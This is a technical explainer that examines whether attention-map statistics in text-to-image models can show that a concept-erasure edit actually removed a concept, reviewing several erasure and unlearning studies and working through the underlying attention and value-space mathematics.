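# Can attention statistics show that a safety edit removed a concept from a model?

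## What do attention maps record, and what counts as removing a concept?

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion turn a written prompt into a picture, and they can draw most things that were common in their training data, including unwanted content. Concept erasure changes such a model after training to stop it from drawing a chosen target, such as nudity or a living painter's style. The corresponding practice for language models is called unlearning. Both are safety edits, which are changes to a trained model that aim to stop it from producing the target.

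Researchers often practise concept removal on harmless targets such as horses. Suppose a developer edits a model to stop it drawing horses, then types "a horse in a field", and the model returns an empty field. The developer also checks a heat map of how strongly each part of the picture drew on the word "horse". In the original model, the map was bright along the animal's back and legs, but in the edited model it is dark. The model may have lost the ability to draw a horse, or the word "horse" may merely no longer trigger that ability.

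The dark map is an invented case, and real maps are harder to interpret. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) includes maps for "horse" before and after several edits. The map stayed compact where the edit worked and scattered over the background where it failed. So before anyone can use a map as evidence, they have to settle what it records and what "lost" would mean.

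Developers make these edits because the alternatives are poor. In *MACE*, which presents a method for erasing up to 100 concepts at once, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace copyrighted artworks, explicit images and deepfakes largely to unfiltered training images from the web. Retraining Stable Diffusion on cleaner data would take more than 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and it might not work, since version 2.0 was trained on a sanitised dataset and still produced explicit content. A filter applied after the model works while the company runs everything on its own servers, but a user who has the source code can easily bypass it. An edit to the weights remains in place when the model is distributed. Lu and colleagues say a good edit should stop both the target phrase and its synonyms from producing the concept, while leaving the output for unrelated subjects unchanged.

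### How attention works

A network does not operate on words directly. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer then lets each position in a sequence collect information from other positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer architecture, gave the standard formula:

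A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = AV

Learned matrices produce Q, K and V from the vectors at each position. Each row of Q is the query for a position that receives information, and the rows of K and V are the keys and values for the positions that provide it. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which scores how well the two match. Dot products tend to be larger when the vectors have more entries, so dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key, keeps the scores in a range where training still works. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the total for that row, so each row of A contains attention weights that sum to 1. Multiplying A by V gives each receiving position a weighted average of the value vectors.

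If a patch of a picture has scaled scores of 2, 0 and 1 for the tokens "horse", "in" and "field", the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The patch therefore receives 0.67 times the value vector for "horse", plus smaller multiples of the other two. If the "horse" score falls to −2 and the other scores stay the same, the weight on "horse" drops to 0.04. The weight on "field" rises to 0.71, although nothing about "field" has changed, because each weight depends on the scores of all the tokens.

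The weight of 0.67 is also only a share. It measures how much of the "horse" value vector reached the patch, but not what that vector contained. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) used this separation to build an editing tool. They combined the weights from a picture of a lemon cake with the values from a prompt for a different cake, and got the new cake in the old composition.

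A real layer runs the whole calculation several times in parallel. Each parallel copy, called a head, has its own learned matrices and its own A. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer.

### Where attention sits in an image generator

To train a diffusion model, developers take a picture, add random noise to it, and train a network to predict the noise they added. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, did this on a compressed version of the picture called a latent, which is much cheaper to process than the pixels. Their training objective is the average of

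‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, y)‖²

where ε is the true noise, z the noisy latent, t the step (how much noise there is), y the text, and ε_θ the network's guess.

To generate an image, the software reverses the process, starting from pure noise determined by a random seed. At each of a few dozen steps, the network estimates the noise that remains and the software subtracts part of that estimate. The early steps settle the composition and the later ones fill in detail. A decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels.

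Stable Diffusion does its estimating with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and then expands it again. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the first version of Stable Diffusion places its attention blocks at the coarser resolutions, between residual blocks that use no attention. The model uses two kinds of attention. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from positions in the picture, so a patch of hoof can draw on a patch of leg without using any words from the prompt. The prompt enters the network through cross-attention, where the queries come from the picture and the keys and values come from vectors that a text encoder produces from the prompt.

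The heat maps in erasure papers usually show cross-attention. Each entry of the attention matrix A is the weight of one token's value at one image position, so the map for "horse" is the "horse" column of A laid out over the image grid. Only the rows of A have to sum to 1, so a token's map can be bright everywhere or dim everywhere, depending on how much weight the other tokens get.

According to *TIDE* (2026), most current state-of-the-art image models use the multimodal diffusion transformer, the design that Stable Diffusion 3 introduced. It joins text and image tokens into one sequence and runs a single attention operation over all of them. *Seg4Diff* (2025) splits the resulting matrix into four blocks according to which type of token attends to which. The image-to-text block corresponds to the older cross-attention map, but each image position now divides its total weight of 1 among image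 positions as well as words. The weight on "horse" can therefore fall simply because image positions attend more to one another.

A language model predicts the next token of a text using self-attention within that text. Before the softmax, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. After each attention layer, a feed-forward layer transforms each position separately, and the preceding attention map does not record this change. The prompt and the answer share one sequence, so the name of a forbidden topic has no separate channel, and nothing corresponds neatly to the cross-attention map that can be laid over an image generator's picture.

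### From weights to statistics

A U-Net with 16 cross-attention layers of 8 heads, run for 50 steps, computes 6,400 maps per token for a single picture. The usual way to combine them comes from *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which enlarges every map to the size of the picture, then adds them up over heads, layers and steps. To make a yes-or-no mask, it keeps each pixel whose value reaches a set fraction of the combined map's maximum. These masks matched hand-drawn outlines of objects well enough to compete with segmentation software trained without labels, which partly explains why people find the maps persuasive.

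*SPARE* (2026), an erasure paper, instead takes only the layers that work on a 16 × 16 grid and averages over the steps. Averaging over heads can hide the effect of an edit, because heads specialise. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) scores heads by how strongly they respond to each visual concept. An edit could silence the few heads that matter for horses while barely changing the average over all heads.

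An attention statistic compresses a map further, into one number. The simplest is attention mass. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, define it for a set of tokens T at step s as

m(s) = (1/N) · Σ A(s, q, i)

where the sum runs over all N image positions q and all tokens i in T. This is the average share of attention that the picture gives to those tokens. Averaging m(s) over all the steps then yields a single figure for the whole generation.

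Mass registers how bright a map is and ignores its shape. For shape, Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, first rescale a token's map so that it sums to 1, writing p(q) for the fraction at position q, and then compute the entropy:

H = −Σ p(q) ln p(q)

High entropy means a diffuse map. On a 16 × 16 grid, an even map has an entropy of ln 256, about 5.55, while a map spread evenly over only 16 cells has an entropy of about 2.77. Calculating entropy involves rescaling the map to sum to 1, which discards its total mass. If an edit cut every weight on "horse" to a hundredth of its old value, the mass would fall a hundredfold but the entropy would not change.

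Entropy is also blind to where the cells are, since 16 cells in a tight block score the same as 16 cells strewn across the sky. Spatial spread tells these apart. One natural version is the variance of the map around its own centre:

V = Σ p(q) · ‖x(q) − c‖²

Here x(q) is the location of position q and c is the average location, weighted by p. A rougher version is the fraction of the picture that passes the threshold of Tang and colleagues. Because that threshold depends on the map's peak, a very faint map can still cover a large area.

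The last family of statistics compares two maps. With p₀ for the original model and p₁ for the edited one, both rescaled to sum to 1, the overlap is

O = Σ min(p₀(q), p₁(q))

which is 1 when the maps coincide and 0 when they have no position in common. Xiao and Legrady use the same pointwise minimum to compare two words within one picture. With yes-or-no masks, the equivalent is intersection over union: the area that both masks cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Work on language models more often reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, write as

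JSD = ½ KL(p₀ ‖ p̄) + ½ KL(p₁ ‖ p̄)

with p̄ the average of the two distributions and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2, about 0.69.

Any before-and-after comparison on images is confounded by changes in the image itself. The queries are computed from the image, and the edited model generates a different one. If it generates a barn on the other side of the field instead of a horse, the change in composition alone will lower the overlap. Using the same seed gives both models the same starting noise, but their latents diverge after the first step.

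### Suppression, disconnection and removal

People who say that a model has "forgotten" horses may mean different things, and an attention map that is consistent with one meaning may not be consistent with the others.

The weakest sense of removal is suppression, in which the target no longer appears in outputs under ordinary prompts. When Saha and colleagues erased "bird", the edited models stopped producing birds for "a bird" but still produced them for "a red bird". Even when no bird appears, the picture is weak evidence that the concept is gone. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a model tends to produce a coherent picture even from gibberish, so a coherent picture of something else does not show whether the model has lost the knowledge or is only avoiding it.

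Disconnection means that the prompt no longer activates a capacity that remains in the network. Suppose an edit replaces the value vectors for "horse" with those for "sky", so that the prompt "a horse" now produces sky. The layers that turn a rough four-legged shape into mane and hooves are unchanged, and some other input may still activate them. *ACE* (2025), which presents an erasure method, acknowledges that blocking the information from a concept's token fails if different words can evoke the concept. It may even be possible to recover the concept without words. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) searched for starting noise from which edited models would reproduce images of the erased concept, and concluded that many erasure methods had not truly removed it.

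Removal is the strong claim that a model can no longer represent or produce the target, as far as a stated class of tests can detect. In the experiments of Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, the model that came closest to removal was one they trained directly to make pictures of the target less likely. The target rarely came back when they searched for inputs that would trigger it or gave the model a half-finished picture to complete, though the model also got noticeably worse at drawing unrelated things. Extra noise during generation still recovered an erased concept in some cases where the searches had failed.

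A claim that a concept was removed makes little sense unless it specifies a class of tests. One recognisable horse disproves removal, but failed attempts to get one don't prove it, because a different kind of test might succeed. In the same study, one edited model held up well when the researchers searched for a text embedding that would restore the target, so an auditor who ran only that search would have reported a removal. But when the researchers showed the model part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, it filled in the rest recognisably.

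Anyone with enough photographs of horses and enough computing time can teach the concept of a horse to a network that never contained it. Every model would therefore fail a test that permits unlimited retraining, whether or not the concept had been removed. A usable claim of removal has to specify what kinds of input the auditors tried, how hard they searched, and how much retraining they allowed.

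### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the standard terms for judging an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. People will rely on such an explanation because it convinces them. The map for "horse" is extremely plausible because the prompt contains the word, the map is dark, and the field is empty, but none of this has any bearing on whether the map is faithful.

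Researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect. If the explanation marks a word as important, deleting that word should change the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight of the many ways to turn this idea into a score, and argues that nobody has fully specified the relation that "faithfulness" names. One of the eight measures whether removing the selected words lowers the model's score, and another checks whether the importance values add up to the changes caused by replacing groups of features.

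*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. The explanation must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs used in the test. Claims that a concept was removed, like claims of faithfulness, are incomplete unless they specify the tests.

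Reading an attention map as an explanation assumes that the weight on a word faithfully measures how much that word mattered to the decision, an assumption Tutek and Šnajder spell out for text classifiers. If the same assumption holds for the image generator, the dark map shows that the word "horse" contributed little to one picture, made from one prompt and one seed. A claim that the concept was removed covers every input in the test class, which may well include half-finished pictures and prompts that never use the word. Those inputs have no "horse" map to inspect.

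## What have researchers concluded about erasure from attention maps?

Papers on concept erasure mostly use attention maps as supporting evidence, in an appendix or a short analysis after the main results. Some researchers conclude from the maps that an edit rewrote the concept or left hardly any trace of it, while others report only that a pattern in the maps accompanies failed erasure. They also disagree about what a successful edit should do to a map.

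### A map that moved from a gas pump to a truck

The most direct claim about an image generator comes from an appendix to *SPARE*, which presents an erasure method that replaces an unwanted concept with a harmless one. In the appendix's example, the researchers overwrote "gas pump" with "garbage truck". They gave the original model and the model under training the same noisy picture but different prompts, and trained the second model to reduce

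‖ε_orig(z, t, "garbage truck") − ε_edit(z, t, "gas pump")‖²

where each ε is a model's estimate of the noise. A second term of the same form keeps the two models in agreement on prompts that should not change. Nothing in this objective refers to attention, so any change in the maps is a by-product of the edit. That makes the maps somewhat better evidence than they would be if the researchers had trained them directly.

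To make the maps, the researchers averaged attention over all heads, all steps and the five cross-attention layers that work on the 16 × 16 grid. They left out the maps from the empty prompt, which the software runs alongside the real one to strengthen the real prompt's effect.

In the original model, the patches that formed the pump drew most on "gas pump". After the edit, the patches that formed the truck did, and this shift grew as fine-tuning continued. The researchers say this confirms that their method rewrites the semantic mapping in the weights, "rather than merely suppressing the original concept". However, they compared only one pair of concepts before and after one edit. They did not quantify the shift or show maps from an edit that failed.

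The edited model draws a truck when someone asks for a gas pump. The truck is the main object in the picture, and "gas pump" is the only phrase in the prompt that names an object, so the phrase's attention map can only fall on the truck. If a developer instead left the model unchanged and added a filter that replaced "gas pump" with "garbage truck" in the prompt, the map for the words in that position would also fall on the truck, even though the model could draw gas pumps as well as it did before.

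The researchers reply to part of this by pointing out that the maps already differ at the first denoising step, before the picture has any recognisable content. They infer that the altered cross-attention drives the change in behaviour. This is the best part of their argument, because if both models start from the same noise, their inputs at the first step are identical and any difference between the maps must come from the weights. But the appendix does not state whether the two runs shared a seed. First-step maps are also hard to read, because maps in this model start out diffuse and become sparser as generation proceeds.

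Even a clear difference at the first step would show only that the edited weights process the phrase differently from the start. An edit that made the network treat "gas pump" as another name for a garbage truck would have this effect. "Rewriting the semantic mapping" is a fair description of such an edit, but the edit only disconnects the phrase from the concept, and the layers that can draw a pump might be intact. The researchers may not mean anything stronger, since their conclusion lists knowledge revival and adversarial attacks among the tests they have yet to run.

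Another experiment in the paper could have supplied a useful control. The researchers overwrote "gas pump" with each of nine other concepts and measured the share of resulting pictures that a classifier still labelled as gas pumps. With "truck" as the replacement, the share was 50% after 150 training steps and zero after 350, while with "chain saw" it was still 42% after 500. Trucks were also the closest of the nine to gas pumps by a standard measure of distance between sets of images, so the maps in the appendix illustrate one of the easiest edits. The chain-saw model would have made a better control, because the same prompt sometimes produced a pump and sometimes did not. If the "gas pump" map settled on the main object in both kinds of picture, it would depend on where that object was and would provide little evidence about the erasure.

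The researchers also tried to tell automatically which of two prompts a picture resembled by comparing the prompts' cross-attention maps. They gave up because the method was ineffective. Many generated pictures have their subject in the centre, which made the maps too hard to tell apart. The same bias would make it hard to distinguish a centred pump from a centred truck by their maps.

### An instruction that barely changed the attention mass

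Zhang and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged and used a prompt that first told the models to forget a target and then asked for a picture of it. The models drew the target anyway. When told to forget Vincent van Gogh, they produced portraits of him and pictures in his style.

To explain the failure, the researchers measured the attention mass on the target concept's name, averaged over all steps. They compared the forgetting prompt with a plain request and also ran a control prompt that restated the concept without asking the model to forget it. The control matters because added words compete for attention whatever they mean. Relative to the plain request, the forgetting prompt lowered the mass on the concept's name by 0.0041 on average, with a median of 0.0025. The words of the instruction received a noticeable share of attention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instruction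 is "noticed" but does not override the link between the concept's name and the picture.

The researchers describe the drop of 0.004 as small compared with the total attention mass on the concept. Its relative size depends on the starting level, which they plot but do not state in the text. If the concept's name initially held 10% of the attention, the drop would be 4% of that share, but if it held 2%, the drop would be 20%.

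Their measurements of the text encoder's output suggest that the attention result may not be needed to explain the failure. For ten concepts, they compared the encoded prompt with an encoded reference phrase such as "a photo of a panda", using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The forgetting instruction lowered the similarity by only 0.045 on average, and the control prompt scored about the same as the forgetting prompt. Deleting the concept's name lowered it by 0.241, whereas deleting words such as "forget" raised it slightly. The image network therefore received a description that still pointed strongly towards the target.

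Zhang and colleagues write that the persistent attention causes the concept to persist, but they never forced the attention down to see whether the concept disappeared. Their attention analysis also lacks a successful case of forgetting, because the forgetting prompts didn't reliably suppress the targets. Their data therefore can't be used to show that the attention mass would have been lower if forgetting had worked.

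The finding that attention stays on a concept when forgetting fails does not imply that a fall in attention means the concept has gone. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they mention among their limitations that attention measurements may miss some of the ways a concept is expressed.

### Scattered attention and failed erasure

Saha and colleagues have the broadest evidence. They applied six erasure methods (UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn) to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their benchmark, SEE, contains 5,056 prompts covering 79 everyday objects, each in 64 combinations of size, colour and material. They generated four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 per model, and used image classifiers and question-answering models to check what the pictures contained.

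The main score, target accuracy, is how often the target appears when a prompt names it, with or without an attribute such as "red". Lower is better. As measured by one of the classifiers, the rate fell from 92.7% in the original model to between 23.1% (RECE) and 34.4% (SPM) after the edits.

The researchers then plotted target accuracy against a normalised measure of attention spread and found what they call a strong positive correlation, meaning that the target survived more often in edited models whose attention was more scattered. RECE did well on both measures. In the example maps, attention scattered most under UCE and SPM.

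The text gives no correlation coefficient, no count of the points and no formula for the spread. If each method contributes one point, the correlation is based on only six points, and a coefficient would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The six methods also differ by only about 11 percentage points in target accuracy. A plot with one point per object would have many more points, but those from the same method would not be independent.

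The original model does not fit the pattern. It draws the target more than nine times in ten, yet Saha and colleagues describe its attention as compact. So scattered attention accompanies the target in models that somebody has tried to edit, but not in the original. Perhaps clumsy edits disturb the connection between a word and its place in the picture without stopping the network from drawing the object, in which case scattered attention would be a sign of damage. Saha and colleagues write that successful erasure "leads to" concentrated attention and that failure "causes" it to scatter. But they compared finished models, so some feature of each method could have produced both the erasure result and the attention pattern.

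The researchers do not present a compact map as proof of removal, and most of their paper is about the ways erasure fails. RECE, for example, had the most favourable combination of target accuracy and spread. After using it to erase "vehicle", they asked for particular vehicles, such as a car or a red car. The classifier found a vehicle in 95.4% of the pictures, compared with 95.7% for the original model. The attention analysis covered only prompts that named the target explicitly, so it could not have revealed this gap.

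Even a stronger correlation would have shown only that spread is related to suppression, because target accuracy measures whether the target appears in the picture. A classifier can check that directly. An attention statistic would be useful in an audit if it predicted something the pictures do not show, such as whether the target will return under a different kind of input. Saha and colleagues did not test whether spread predicts anything of that kind.

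### Heatmaps of classifiers

Some earlier papers on unlearning also contain "attention maps", but of a different kind. *Boundary Unlearning* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers, which label pictures instead of generating them. Its face-recognition model is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with no attention layers, so it has no attention weights to plot. For the maps, the paper cites Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which parts of a picture mattered to the model's output. Such maps are usually called saliency maps.

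Grad-CAM starts from the network's last feature maps, each of which records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. It weights them by their influence on the score for a chosen label, adds them up and sets negative values to zero:

L(q) = max(0, Σ αₖ Fₖ(q))

Fₖ(q) is the strength of pattern k at position q, and αₖ is the gradient of the label's score with respect to Fₖ, averaged over positions.

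Chen and colleagues trained a model to recognise ten celebrities, then used two methods to make it forget one of them. Boundary Shrink relabelled each photo of that person as the other celebrity the model was most likely to mistake it for, and fine-tuned the model on the new labels. Boundary Expanding trained the model to put the photos into an extra dummy class, then deleted that class. Accuracy on the forgotten person's training photos fell from 98.6% to 1.5% with Boundary Shrink and 4.2% with Boundary Expanding.

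The heatmaps moved from the face to the background, completely for Boundary Shrink and partly for Boundary Expanding. Chen and colleagues conclude that the output of the edited model "contains hardly any information about the forgetting data", which is a narrower claim than one about the whole network. They also support it with a separate test where an attacker tries to infer from the output whether a photo was in the training data.

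Their comparison is strong because they also retrained a model without the forgotten person. That model never learned the label, so its heatmap serves as a reference for the edited model's, and both fell outside the face. None of the image-generator studies has a comparable reference, largely because retraining Stable Diffusion is expensive.

The resemblance to the retrained model still does not show that the information is gone. A ResNet-50 averages each feature map over the picture and passes the averages through one final layer, so αₖ is proportional to the weight that layer gives to pattern k. Suppose there are only two patterns. A facial pattern has strength 3 on the face and 0 on the background, and a wall pattern has strength 0 on the face and 2 on the background. If the final layer gives them weights of 1 and −0.5, the heatmap is 3 on the face and 0 on the background, where the negative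 value is set to zero. If only the final layer changes, and the weights become −1 and 0.5, the heatmap becomes 0 on the face and 1 on the background, even though the facial pattern still has strength 3 on the face.

The heatmap has moved off the face, as in the published figure, but the facial pattern is as strong as before. Anyone could use that pattern again by retuning the final layer. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model, so the earlier layers may have changed too, but the heatmap alone can't show whether they did. The model also still had to recognise the other nine celebrities, so it must have kept much of what it had learned about faces.

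Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution*, likewise say that attention-map visualisations confirm that their method, MU-Mis, is effective. They ran most of their experiments on ResNet-18, another convolutional network without attention layers, and cite both Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad measures how a label's score responds to small changes in each pixel and averages the result over several noisy copies of the picture.

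MU-Mis works by changing that same response. For each picture x that the model should forget, it reduces

‖∇ₓ f_c(x)‖² − ‖∇ₓ f_c′(x)‖²

where f_c is the score for the correct label, f_c′ is the score for a randomly chosen wrong one, and ∇ₓ measures sensitivity to changes in the picture. A heatmap made from the gradient of f_c should therefore change if training goes to plan, whether or not the network has lost the underlying knowledge.

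The stronger evidence for MU-Mis is how the edited model behaves. When the researchers made a model forget one class of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled pictures, accuracy on that class fell from 79.7% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 76.4%. A model retrained without the class scored zero and 76.5%. The two models therefore classify alike, but these figures don't measure how much of the class the edited network still represents internally.

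### Which direction counts as success?

To use an attention statistic, an auditor must know in advance whether a good edit should raise or lower it, and published findings do not settle this. Saha and colleagues, citing work by Oriyad and colleagues (2025) on objects missing from generated pictures, say that attention in an unedited model is compact when the object appears and diffuse when it does not. They found the reverse in their own edited models. *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* trains an added token to draw attention away from the target's name, so its edit is meant to produce a dark map.

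| Pattern in the map | Model | How the researchers read it |
|---|---|---|
| Compact on the object's name | Original | The object is in the picture (Saha and colleagues) |
| Diffuse on the object's name | Original | The object is missing (Saha and colleagues) |
| Compact on the target's name | Edited | Erasure worked (Saha and colleagues) |
| Diffuse on the target's name | Edited | Erasure failed (Saha and colleagues) |
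| Target's name moves to a new object | Edited | The edit rewrote the concept (*SPARE*) |
| An attribute moves to a new object | Edited | The edit had a harmful side effect (Saha and colleagues) |
| Mass on the target's name barely falls | Original, told to forget | Forgetting failed (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Mass moves from the target's name to an added token | Edited | Erasure worked (*Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection*) |

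The reversal between original and edited models is the most serious conflict. Suppose an auditor studies the original model and finds a level of attention spread that separates pictures with horses from pictures without them. She then applies that threshold to an edited model like those Saha and colleagues tested. She would wrongly conclude that the horse is absent where the erasure failed, because the attention there is scattered, and that it is present where the erasure succeeded, because the attention there is compact. She could catch both mistakes by looking at the pictures, but then she would be relying on the pictures rather than the attention statistics.

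Relocated attention is also ambiguous because an auditor can't interpret it without knowing the purpose of the edit. Saha and colleagues erased "bench" and asked for a wooden bench with a bird. The bench disappeared, the attention for "wooden" moved to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. In prompts of this type, the erased object's attribute appeared on the other object in 35% of the original model's pictures and in 52% to 61% of the edited models' pictures. The maps for "wooden" and "gas pump" both moved to an object that the word had not previously described. *SPARE* counts the movement for "gas pump" as success because the edit was meant to make that phrase produce something else, whereas the wooden bird was unintended.

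Some of the conflict disappears if a word's map covers whatever the word helped to draw. That would explain the ordinary behaviour of the original model, the garbage truck and the wooden bird, as well as the compact maps after successful erasure, provided that the target's name helped to draw a substitute object. It does not explain the failures in which the horse is still there and the attention for "horse" is scattered over the background. In those pictures the network must have drawn the horse without concentrating attention on its name. Saha and colleagues do not investigate how. If their finding holds up, a badly disrupted map may indicate that the target has survived.

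The studies also measured different properties of attention. *SPARE* measured where it went, Zhang and colleagues measured its total, and Saha and colleagues measured how widely it spread. Attention can scatter without any change in its total, so all three observations could be correct. A report that an edit "changed the attention map" is therefore of little use unless it names the statistic and the change the researchers expected.

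To find out what attention maps should look like after real removal, researchers would need a generator that never learned the target concept, just as Chen and colleagues had a classifier that never learned theirs. They could get one by training a small image generator twice, once with pictures of horses and once without. If an edited model's maps resembled those of the generator trained without horses, and the maps of known failures did not, researchers would at least have a basis for choosing a direction.

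## Can the attention map and the concept change independently?

Published studies disagree about how a good edit should change an attention map, partly because different edits change different parts of the attention layer. A cross-attention layer uses one set of matrices to compute its attention weights and another to compute the content it passes on, so an edit can change either one without changing the other.

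### Keys set the weights and values carry the content

Let C be the matrix of text vectors for the prompt, with one row per token, and let X hold the image features that enter the layer, with one row per image position. The layer then computes

Q = XW_Q, K = CW_K, V = CW_V

The attention weights A depend only on Q and K, not on the value matrix W_V. If a developer replaces W_V with a new matrix W_V′ and gives the layer the same X and C, A stays the same, and so does every statistic computed from it, including mass, entropy, spread and overlap. But the output, AV, changes by AC(W_V′ − W_V), which can be arbitrarily large.

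An edit to the key matrix W_K changes the attention map but leaves every value vector unchanged, so the output becomes a different weighted average of the same vectors. An average can't be lower than its smallest input. So if every token's value vector contained some of the horse concept, no change to the keys could reduce the amount in the output below the smallest amount in any of those vectors.

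*Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the keys the "Where" pathway and the values the "What" pathway. The labels are a good rough guide, but a key edit can also affect what appears, because a value that gets no attention weight contributes nothing to the image.

"Content" here means only what the prompt delivers to the picture, so wiping it out disconnects the word without necessarily removing the concept.

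### One image position and three tokens

Suppose one image position attends to "a", "horse" and the end-of-text token, which the software adds after every prompt. Their logits, the scores before the softmax, are 0, 2 and 1, which gives attention weights of 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. Suppose also that their value vectors contain 0, 1 and 0.6 units of horse-content. The end-of-text token contains some because the text encoder mixes earlier words into later tokens. The position then receives 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 0.6 = 0.812 units of horse-content.

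One developer removes all the horse-content from the values. Another leaves the values alone and lowers the logit for "horse" from 2 to −2.

| | Weight on "a" | Weight on "horse" | Weight on end-of-text | Horse-content in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.812 |
| Horse-content removed from the values | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0 |
| Logit for "horse" lowered to −2 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.458 |

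The first edit removes all horse-content from the output but leaves the attention map unchanged. The second cuts the weight on "horse" by 95%, which would turn the map almost black, but reduces the horse-content by only 44%. Cutting the weight to zero would barely help, because the output would still have a horse-content of 0.439. An auditor who had only the maps would pass only the second edit.

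The result depends on the end-of-text token's horse content of 0.6. If that were zero, the output's horse content would equal the attention weight on "horse", and the second edit would cut both by 95%. A dark map is therefore a good measure of lost content when the named token is the only one that carries the concept and its value vector has not changed, but the map doesn't show whether either condition holds.

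### Where the lost weight goes

Because the attention weights sum to 1, any weight "horse" loses goes to other tokens. In the example, most of it went to the end-of-text token, which also carried horse content. In a real model, much of it may go to an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of the text's meaning. The usual explanation is that a head must distribute its full weight even when no token has useful content, and training leads it to put that weight where it does little harm.

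The start-of-text token in Stable Diffusion is well suited to act as a sink. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEED* that its vector is the same for every prompt, because it always comes first and the encoder lets each token draw only on itself and earlier ones. The vector therefore cannot contain anything about the horse in a particular prompt.

Suppose the example also had a start-of-text token with a logit of 4 and no horse-content. That token would take 83% of the weight, leaving 0.112 for "horse", and the output would contain 0.137 units of horse-content. Lowering the logit for "horse" to −2 would cut its weight by 98% and the horse-content by 78%. The map would be similarly dark with or without the start-of-text token, but the same logit change removes nearly twice as large a share of the content when that token acts as a sink and absorbs the lost weight. An auditor therefore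 needs to know which tokens gained weight as well as which one lost it.

An edit can also darken a word's attention map without changing the word itself. If the edit raised the logit of the start-of-text token, which acts as an attention sink, the weight on every word in the prompt would fall. An auditor could detect this by comparing the maps for "horse" and "field", unless they had already rescaled each map to sum to 1.

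### Erasing a concept through its values

Some erasure methods exploit the separation deliberately. Wang and colleagues' method, AdaVD, leaves the stored weights alone and alters the value vectors while the model is generating a picture. In each cross-attention layer, it compares the value v for each token of the prompt with a value v_t computed from the target concept's name, and subtracts the part of v that points along v_t:

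v′ = v − δ · (v_t · v / v_t · v_t) · v_t

The factor δ controls the strength of the erasure. It is close to its maximum when v and v_t point in similar directions and close to zero otherwise, which protects unrelated words.

Suppose v is (3, 1), v_t is (2, 0) and δ is 1. The dot product of v with v_t is 6, and that of v_t with itself is 4, so the method subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) from v and leaves (0, 1). This removes everything along the target direction and keeps the rest. The layer then multiplies the new values by the attention map it has already computed. AdaVD edits the values at every position except the start-of-text token, so it can also remove target content from the end-of-text token, which the key edit in the worked example could not do.

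Wang and colleagues tested the method on the cartoon dog Snoopy, using the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The method lowered the score for Snoopy prompts from 28.51 to 20.28. MACE, whose training directly suppresses the target's attention map, lowered it to 20.78. The two methods suppressed Snoopy about equally well, even though they should affect the map very differently. The researchers did not compare the maps, so this difference is only predicted from how the methods work.

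*SPEED* makes a permanent edit of the same kind by changing only the value matrices. After Li and colleagues used it to erase 100 celebrities, a face detector recognised the erased people in 5.9% of the pictures, down from 90.2%. It still recognised other celebrities in 85.5%, compared with 89.7% before the edit. These figures establish only that the edit suppressed the concepts. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) brought some concepts back in models edited this way by adding directions from the original model's activations.

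Real value vectors are also more complex than the single number in the worked example. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) criticises existing value-space methods for treating v_t as though it contained only the target concept, when it may also contain structure that other concepts need, such as the general look of a cartoon or a face. "Horse-content" is therefore a simplification, because part of what makes up a horse also helps make up a cow.

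### Changes that reach the map indirectly

The exact result holds for one layer that receives the same inputs before and after the edit. In a whole model, only the first cross-attention layer at the first denoising step is sure to meet this condition after a value-only edit, and only if both runs start from the same noise. That layer's output changes, so later layers compute different queries and their maps may shift. The next denoising step then starts from a different image.

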